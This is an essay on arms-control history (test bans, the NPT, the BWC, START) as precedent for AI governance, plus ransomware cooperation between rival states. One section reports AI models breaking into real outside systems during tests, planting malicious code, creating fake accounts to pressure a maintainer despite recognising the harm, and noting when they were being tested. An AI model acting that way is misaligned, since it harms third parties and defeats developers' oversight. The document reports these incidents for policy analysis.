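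The numbers were therefore probably not the real obstacle. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Memoirs can be self-serving, but the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had reached the same conclusion in July 1962. He wrote in a telegram, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that hiding his relative weakness was probably more important. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and the secret that inspections would have exposed was Soviet weakness.

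The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into new efforts to agree on a nuclear test ban, but the talks stayed deadlocked for another eight months. The deadlock ended after secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963. The two governments also agreed that month to set up a hotline. The treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, and a ban on those would have required inspectors.

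The partial test ban ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, which was a large gain for public health, but it did little to slow the arms race. The American military supported the ban on condition that underground testing continued, and underground tests became routine. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

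In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Moscow also feared their spread, above all to West Germany. This shared fear made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible during the thaw of the later 1960s. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that the treaty came into force in 1970, about 25 years after the first bomb.

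The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. At first it checked mainly the material and sites that governments declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty that received regular inspections, exploited this. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a complex they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the agency's board approved a voluntary model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on much more of their nuclear industry and allow inspectors to visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of enriched uranium. Most members of the treaty have since brought it into force.

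An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The IAEA's monitoring outlasted the political deal it supported, but Wasil and colleagues stress that the agency can only inspect and report, and cannot punish anyone.

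The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the equipment and training this proposal led to sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A scheme that rewards members with AI technology would carry a similar risk. Still, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared, although American alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of that. The treaty has not been able to stop a determined government. North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

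Its members failed to agree on a final document at their 2026 review conference, and negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft, according to *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026).

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. States signed it in 1972, at the height of détente, and it came into force in 1975. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme unilaterally in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it, so the convention required little of the United States. It had no inspection system, but a member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

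In 1973, the year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that came to employ more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments saw a strong sign of the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The United States voiced its suspicions, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

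Members have submitted annual confidence-building reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks since 1987, but these rely on governments' honesty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Its ambassador argued that a violator could still hide work in undeclared facilities. According to Wasil and colleagues, the US government also feared that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information.

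Inspections might not have caught Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much of the same equipment. In Iraq, UN inspectors with sweeping powers worked for four years before the government admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Verification matters, but the Soviet case alone does not prove that better verification would have been enough.

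### START and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their arsenals to each other most fully under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties. Talks began in 1982, when relations were very bad, and succeeded as the Cold War ended. START I, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads, as counted under agreed rules.

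Each government gave the other data on the number and location of its weapons. Each could then check the other's data by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. Inspectors visited bases, sometimes at short notice, and kept a permanent watch at certain factories, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned or limited item. To hide a missile, a state would have had to keep its records consistent for years with what could be seen at its bases and factory gates.

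Verifying some agreements required special instruments. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Any trained expert could check such a measurement against an agreed standard.

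New START followed in 2011, after the United States tried to repair relations with Russia. It lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data twice a year and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year, but they gave up permanent monitoring of factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust explain the change.

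Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance. The next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

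Detection of violations often worked, although there is some truth in Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Moscow's record of compliance was extremely poor throughout. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and Moscow later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. A joint commission settled the disputes under START I. New START's instruments worked for as long as both sides allowed their use, and the treaty ended because of the war in Ukraine and the failure to negotiate a successor.

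### What the successful agreements had in common

| Agreement | Political climate | Could outsiders count or detect the thing limited? | Who had to agree | What each side gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Growing hostility | Partly: mines and large plants | Two powers, one of them armed | Little for Moscow |
| Partial test ban (1963) | Thaw after a crisis | Yes: explosions in the open | Three nuclear powers | Less fallout, with underground tests still allowed |
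| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Thaw, with a shared fear of new nuclear states | Mostly: nuclear material and plants | Two superpowers first, then nearly every state | Fewer nuclear rivals, or help with nuclear energy |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Détente | No | Nearly every state | An end to weapons of doubtful use |
| START I and New START (1994, 2011) | End of the Cold War, then a brief repair of relations | Yes: missiles, bombers and warheads | Two | Equal limits and a view of the other's arsenal |

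Agreements were easier to reach when the weapons or facilities could be counted or detected, but this was not sufficient. No agreement was reached in 1946, even though there were few bombs and few plants to count. Having few parties also helped. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has near-universal membership, had a core that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on before other states joined. The terms of the bargain seem to have mattered most. In each successful case, both sides preferred the agreement to having none, and both knew this. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but evidently valued the weapons more than the bargain, and nothing in the convention made keeping them less attractive.

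Crises gave leaders a motive for arms control, but they could act on it only once relations improved. The Cuban missile crisis led to a test ban only after such a thaw, and the most intrusive inspections came when the Cold War was nearly over. Critics can fairly say that arms control works best when states need it least. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Dodge and Hochberg cite, thought it politically impossible for true adversaries to agree on meaningful limits. The partial test ban is weak evidence against that claim. Both sides stopped testing in the open air while they were still enemies, but they gave up little that they could not do underground.

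### How AI compares

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for AI, but in several respects biology is closer.

An AI model, like a pathogen, is easy to hide, unlike a missile, which is large and sits in a known place. The chips and data centres behind the most capable models are easier to find, so negotiators would probably count those instead. Cold War negotiators also relied on a proxy when they limited missile launchers in the 1970s. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, which made the number of launchers an increasingly poor measure of the danger. Compute has the same weakness, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Fujimoto and Benz add that no instrument can yet measure a model's harmful potential as conclusively as the neutron detector identified a missile. Dodge and Hochberg go further, arguing that chips cannot be usefully inspected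 or capped, though the export controls they favour also depend on knowing where chips are.

Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, but private companies build frontier AI and may resist inspections that endanger their secrets. Companies' interests helped defeat the biological weapons protocol in 2001. The chemical industry is a more hopeful precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit private plants, and any member can demand a surprise inspection that the accused state cannot refuse. No member used that right in the convention's first 25 years, so it is less proven than the routine visits. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe add that companies sometimes welcome controls that raise their profits, open government markets to them or keep them from losing access to other markets.

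Banning bombs cost the civilian economy almost nothing, but limits on AI could cost a great deal because companies already use it across the economy and expect far more from it. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a related difference in military value. Once a country can certainly retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, which is why Washington and Moscow could accept equal limits. Nobody has identified a similar point at which further advances in AI would add little. Daley infers that a state which expects its lead to bring a lasting monopoly has no reason to accept even an agreement that only gives each side warning of the other's advances. This may be the most serious difference, because it affects whether states want an agreement at all, and better monitoring would not remove it.

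AI also changes faster than states have usually negotiated arms-control agreements. The test ban took five years, START I took nine, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer still if counted from 1945. Wasil and colleagues found that existing agreements also struggled to adapt to new technologies, as New START did with hypersonic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention did with synthetic biology. However, negotiators finished New START in about a year, largely because START I had already supplied the definitions, procedures and trained inspectors. An early agreement on AI might therefore save time later, even if its limits were weak.

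Nuclear weapons differ most from AI in how hard they are to copy. A country that steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take years and large plants to make. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads an open-weight model, can run the model on suitable hardware and copy it. Pathogens also multiply, though growing and spreading them takes skill and equipment. Training a new frontier model still requires a very large amount of compute, so limits on training would resemble nuclear controls more than limits on possession would. McNamara therefore doubts that stigma alone could restrain AI as it has helped to restrain nuclear weapons, and suggests adding licences and chip tracking.

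The number of actors an agreement must cover depends on what it limits. Few companies can train a frontier model, and most of them are in two countries, so an agreement on the largest training runs could start with about as many governments as START did. Vaynman and Volpe think two would be too few, because Europe and others also have significant capabilities. Daley notes that even a bilateral deal would need help from third countries that host chips and cloud services. An agreement on using or copying existing models would have to cover millions of people, far more than anyone tried to inspect under these treaties.

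Two further differences concern motives. By 1946 people had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the dangers of AI may seem subtle or far-fetched by comparison. They also think that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and Stalin's Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed. They wrote that in 2021, and relations between Washington and Beijing since then give less reason for confidence.

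### Marking military systems or acting early

Vaynman and Volpe expect an "IAEA for AI" to fail because inspecting a general-purpose model could reveal so much about a country's economy and military. They instead want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable marks in military systems, run those systems on separate hardware and submit to audits.

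Rockets are a precedent for military and civilian uses of a technology becoming easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept large launchers above ground. Outsiders could then distinguish the two, although neither government had made the change for that purpose.

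The example shows that design choices can make later agreements easier. It is less certain that a state would mark its most secret systems, or let a rival audit them, when it could easily leave the mark off. Separating military from civilian AI would also do little about a civilian model that escapes its developers' control or helps a small actor make a pathogen, so the cartel would be regulating the wrong systems if those dangers are why rivals cooperate.

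Shaw and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis, including the difficulty of telling military from civilian uses, but conclude instead that governments should seek restraint before a technology becomes militarised or hard to restrict. In April 2026 their institute brought more than a hundred experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Pacific Grove, California, for what they call the Asilomar process. The organisers later published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help govern risks in advance. Shaw and colleagues say that several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed the need to continue the process. They also admit that many companies do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

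The name comes from a 1975 conference at the same place, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The biologists depended heavily on public grants, so governments could turn their advice into conditions of funding. AI companies have private funding and face competitors, and the new principles do not bind them.

States have nevertheless agreed to limit weapons before deploying them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either superpower had stationed any there. Individual governments have also gone first, as the Soviet Union did when it stopped nuclear testing in 1958 and the United States did when Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. McNamara recommends that one power do the same for AI by taking a voluntary step and pressing the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most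 likely to go first.

Neither superpower badly wanted bombs in orbit, however, and Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought nearly useless. The Baruch Plan also came early, when only the United States had the bomb, but it failed because the Soviet Union was determined to build its own. Early limits on AI therefore have the best chance where they cover systems that neither Washington nor Beijing yet depends on, such as AI that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Limits on frontier AI in general would come after both countries have invested heavily in it, and would need to give each of them something in return for holding back.

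## Can shared threats such as ransomware bring rivals together?

Rival states that cannot agree to limit each other may still have common enemies, such as criminal gangs. A government can help catch a gang without giving up any weapons, chips or research, and each success might build trust for harder negotiations. Ransomware is a good test because governments have tried to cooperate against it since 2021. Ransomware gangs use malicious software to lock or steal a victim's files, then demand money to restore them or keep them private. They attack hospitals, pipelines and food companies, often from a country whose police do not pursue them.

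### Why a common enemy might be easier

Rivals have helped each other with dangerous technology before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* No government can handle some dangers alone, such as criminal groups that work across borders. The paper cites American and Chinese agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. A state may also make itself safer by helping its rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A Soviet warhead in the wrong hands would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

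Such cooperation should be fairly stable, judging by the repeated game used earlier for the AI race. A state that stops pursuing criminals while its rival continues saves some effort but gains no lead that could decide a war. T, the payoff from cheating alone, is therefore only slightly above R, the payoff when both cooperate. If T is 3.5 instead of 5 and the other invented numbers are unchanged (R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9), cooperation survives even if the rival takes 15 periods to respond, compared with six in the race.

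But this holds only if the threat hurts both sides. P is what each state receives when neither cooperates, and it may be almost as high as R for a state that the criminals leave alone. With P at 2.9, cooperation survives a delay of only one period. If P is higher than R, the state has no reason to cooperate.

Rivals can also choose how closely to work together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue it jointly. Two governments that each prosecute their own gangs are coordinating, and they need to tell each other very little. Ransomware often requires more. According to the news site HSToday, Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior cyber official, said in 2021 that the attackers might be in one country, the exchanges that moved their money in two others, and their servers in a fourth,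 fifth or sixth.

### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline system in the United States, for six days. That October the White House held the first meeting of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which had just over 30 members. Membership grew to 50 by 2023 and 68 by 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Contributes to the International Counter Ransomware Initiative Summit* (2025) put the number at 76 in December 2025. Most members are countries, but Interpol and the World Bank also belong.

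In the joint statement of the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023), members agreed that national government institutions should not pay ransoms, since each payment helps to finance the next attack. The pledge does not bind companies such as Colonial Pipeline, which had paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Victims may also feel they have no alternative to paying when their business or patients are at risk, a problem that Singapore's digital minister described in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (Teo, 2025) and that the pledge does not solve.

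The US Treasury also promised to share data on the cryptocurrency wallets that gangs use. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly, so an exchange that knows a wallet belongs to a gang can refuse to turn its contents into ordinary money. Gangs respond by opening new wallets and using mixers, which pool many people's payments to hide where the money came from.

In the third pledge, members promised to help any other member whose government or vital services came under attack. According to the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2024), the United States started a fund that year for this help and for training. Only five members asked for help through the initiative's portal between the 2024 and 2025 summits, although Teo counted more than 5,700 ransomware cases worldwide in the first nine months of 2025. Some governments probably asked their allies directly.

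"We are failing to deter or degrade ransomware actors," members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative wrote in *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025). They published no joint statement at their sixth summit, on 16 October 2026. In *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso (2026) question whether it still has the momentum to meet the threat. Attacks might have risen faster without the initiative, but nobody can measure this well because many victims never report an attack.

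Russia and China have never been members. When reporters asked Neuberger in 2021 why the White House had not invited them, she said it was raising ransomware with both governments directly. Teo says the initiative welcomes any country, whatever its ideology, that will hold the criminals to account and deny them shelter. But Russia would be joining a group that promised in 2022 to increase the political consequences for countries that harbour ransomware gangs. Axios' *37 governments band together against ransomware* noted that the gangs mostly hide in countries outside the initiative, such as Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. Members can trace money, warn one another and repair the damage, but they can rarely arrest the people responsible.

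### Russia's arrest of REvil members

The United States had meanwhile approached Russia directly. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, American officials suggested that the criminals might be in Russia but stressed that they did not think the Russian government was involved. Tufts University's *Mutual Warning* notes that this amounted to an offer to discuss cooperation. Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva that June and set up a group of experts on ransomware. The United States gave Russia information about people there who had attacked critical infrastructure.

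On 14 January 2022, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that it had broken up REvil, a gang that had extorted hundreds of millions of dollars. The FSB had moved against 14 suspects and seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 luxury cars, according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*. The agency said it had acted on an American request that identified the gang's leader. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an unnamed official said one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack, and credited Biden's diplomacy.

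Others were suspicious of the timing because Russia had about 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, reported that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to ease the tension. The White House official did not think the two were connected but would not speak for the Kremlin's motives. Both explanations may be true, since Russia could have used American information to make a gesture it already wanted to make.

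Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the expert group never met again. In April Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Washington had unilaterally closed the channel after Russia sent it proposals for further joint work (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). An American spokesperson said only that the group had not met since the war began (CyberScoop, *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*, 2022).

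The criminal case then narrowed. Russian officials complained that the Americans had not sent enough evidence about the ransomware attacks. Prosecutors could reportedly show only that the suspects had used card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. Oleg Shakirov, an independent analyst in Moscow, thought the complaint might look like an excuse but did not find it surprising, because the victims were abroad and Russian investigators would need evidence from them or from American police.

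In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four members of the REvil gang to between four and a half and six years. The following June, four others received five-year sentences but were released because they had already spent long enough in detention, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. Charges over the attacks on foreign companies did not progress. An American court, by contrast, sentenced Yaroslav Vasinsky, a Ukrainian who had worked with REvil, to more than 13 years.

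The case shows that an expert channel between hostile governments can lead to arrests within seven months. It also shows that such work is easy to stop, since each prosecution needed new cooperation from the other side. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 lasted through later crises, perhaps because keeping it open did not require either government to grant the other new help each time. Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025) reports that Khramov said in December 2025 that joint work could restart under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal matters. That treaty was already in force when the REvil evidence stopped flowing, so a lack of law was not the main problem.

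### Criminals whom a government finds useful

Another explanation for the weak prosecutions is that Moscow did not want to lose its hackers. The security company Recorded Future argues in *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) that Russia has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. It says Moscow gives up those it can spare and protects those useful for gathering information or pressuring other countries. One defence lawyer in the REvil case proposed that the court release the suspects to work for the Russian security services, although Shakirov cautioned against reading a change of policy into a lawyer's appeal to patriotism.

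If Recorded Future is right, the payoffs in the game change. When cooperation fails, the Kremlin keeps a useful tool and loses little, because gangs based in Russia have usually spared Russian victims. It may therefore arrest criminals only when it wants something in return. Russia does not protect them completely, though, as Recorded Future also describes a series of high-profile Russian arrests and seizures after Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in May 2024. It calls them a departure from almost total non-interference.

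China may have a stronger interest than Russia in stopping ransomware, because gangs have hit it hard. In November 2023 the LockBit gang attacked the American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. The attack cost the bank money and frightened American regulators. Still, Western governments accuse China of using private hackers for espionage, and a state that hires hackers may be reluctant to expose them to foreign police.

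### What cheaper attacks do to the bargain

AI changes this calculation because it may let a gang do without skilled members, and eventually without a government's protection. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In the past a campaign of that size would usually have needed a team.

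Models have improved greatly since then. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network without human help. Both succeeded in every run that finished, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the hardest network was $168 per run, so a $500,000 ransom would pay for almost 3,000 runs.

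Criminals would probably do worse than these results suggest. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A company that sells access to a model can also watch for misuse and close accounts, but these measures don't stop criminals who run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

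The strongest open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot released the model in October and published its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, a small reduction compared with the gain over its predecessor, which had scored 33. Moonshot's decision shows that a Chinese developer was willing to give up some performance to address misuse.

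Criminals who need less help from a state are also harder for that state to control. Moscow can tell a few well-known gangs to leave Russian hospitals alone, but it has less influence over thousands of people with a downloaded AI model, many of them outside Russia. This should make more governments see ransomware as a danger to themselves. But tools that make intrusions easier are just as attractive to intelligence agencies, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give them up to keep them from criminals.

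The two governments also have different interests in open-weight models. Many leading Chinese companies publish their weights, while the strongest American models are closed, so a ban on publishing dangerous models would hurt China more. Before talks in September, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). A shared pre-release test of hacking ability would be less one-sided than a ban, provided American companies also had to pass it before selling access to their models.

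### AI systems outside their makers' control

Ransomware gangs want money, and a government may be able to use them. It is harder to see what a government would gain from an AI system that neither it nor the system's maker can control, so the threat of losing control of AI may be a better basis for cooperation. That danger was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

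Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its staff had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The models broke into outside systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide this but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had dismissed signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. According to *The Indian Express*, Google's case involved three companies.

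In a more troubling British test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute reported no harm, but it replayed the scenario to find out why the model did this and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked just as often when researchers told it explicitly that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm and attack anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. In a separate report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

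All these incidents began in tests of hacking ability, and the British institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards. People also made mistakes, such as leaving a connection open. As far as the disclosures show, no model escaped for good or copied itself beyond its makers' reach. The incidents therefore only weakly suggest that AI is about to escape human control everywhere, but they are good evidence that a developer's instructions and test environment may not contain a capable model.

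The victims of such an accident could be in any country. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, it would probably look at first like an attack by American intelligence. Beijing would need to learn quickly that nobody had ordered it, and have some reason to believe that. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September could carry the message. Because the disclosures came from American companies and a British institute, they reveal little about how often Chinese models do the same. If the Chinese government heard about such accidents only from Americans, it might blame them on American carelessness.

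### Weaknesses in common cryptography

States also depend on much of the same mathematics to protect their secrets. Cryptography keeps bank transfers private and proves that a software update comes from its maker. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported, according to a summary on Digg, that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI systems had found.

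On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) opposes slowing the research. She argues for careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, an American pause would not keep the world's encryption safe, and would mainly delay the people trying to replace it. Replacement is slow, and the American government's plan for encryption that can withstand quantum computers runs until 2035.

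Publishing a weakness helps attackers at once, whereas defenders may need years to update every bank terminal and satellite, so some delay before publication is sensible. But the National Security Agency, which both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, may be tempted to keep a weakness secret so that it can exploit it. China's security services face the same choice. Each could decide that a flaw is worth more as a source of intelligence than as a warning to the other side.

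That reasoning holds only if no one else knows about the flaw. As more companies in more countries obtain strong models, a rival or a gang becomes more likely to find the same flaw and use it against the government that hid it. China has its own encryption standards for much domestic use, so a flaw in one American standard might not affect it. A flaw in mathematics that both countries' standards rely on would affect both, and the two governments would then have the most to gain from replacing the affected systems at the same time.

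### Laws that include the rivals

Two legal instruments cover, or could cover, the United States, Russia and China. The first is Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan for selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, to pass laws against helping such actors obtain them, and to control the materials and technology involved. It binds all UN members, whether or not they sign it. Some governments objected that 15 Council members were making law for everyone else.

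The Security Council committee for Resolution 1540 reviews states' reports and matches requests for help with offers, but it cannot inspect or punish states. Its mandate runs until November 2032. The resolution could arguably already oblige a government to act if a terrorist group used AI to develop a biological weapon, because the duty covers such weapons regardless of the tools used to make them. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks. The permanent members could agree on it because none of them wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons. Some of them employ hackers, and they have no similar agreement about hackers.

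The second instrument is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It requires parties to outlaw a list of computer crimes and to help one another collect electronic evidence, which the REvil prosecutors said they lacked. States began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as signatories, along with Britain, France and the European Union. By 29 September 2026, after Canada, India and others had signed, it showed 95 signatories, but the United States was not among them.

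Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the convention by then. It takes effect 90 days after 40 states become parties, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and signing closes on 31 December 2026. All three ratifying states have opted out of the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same.

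Human-rights groups have welcomed the US absence from the UN cybercrime convention. Its evidence-sharing rules cover any crime with a maximum sentence of four years or more, and a critic quoted in SC Media's *US absence from UN cybercrime treaty praised by groups over privacy abuse* pointed out that in many countries this includes peaceful protest and journalism. A police force could ask a foreign government for a dissident's messages through the same channel it used to pursue a ransomware gang. Parties can refuse some requests, but critics doubt that every party will. Democracies that want rivals in a treaty on AI crime will face the same problem, because those rivals will help define the crimes.

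Many Western governments prefer to use the older Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, to which the United States belongs. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), but Russia and China have not joined.

| Arrangement | United States | Russia and China | Main duty | Status in late 2026 |
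|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Ransomware Initiative | Member | Outside | Voluntary pledges to share data and help victims | 76 members |
| Resolution 1540 | Bound | Bound | Keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors | In force since 2004 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Not signed | Signed, not ratified | Outlaw computer crimes and share evidence | 3 of 40 parties needed |
| Budapest Convention | Party | Outside | Similar, with a narrower list of crimes | 82 parties |

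No arrangement in the table commits all three powers to act against cybercriminals. But all three take part in a permanent UN forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. Its agenda, summarised in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), included a directory of officials whom governments can contact.

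### What rivals could safely tell each other

Even governments that want to stop the same attackers may fear what they would reveal by working together. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in joint research on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose national secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

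They then compare four kinds of work against these risks. They consider testing for dangerous abilities one of the harder areas, because testers need techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and a rival could use them to improve its own systems. A study of how AI might attack a country's power grid could also require detailed knowledge of that grid. Shared infrastructure is difficult too, since researchers could use a joint computing cluster for weapons as easily as for safety, while general testing software carries less risk.

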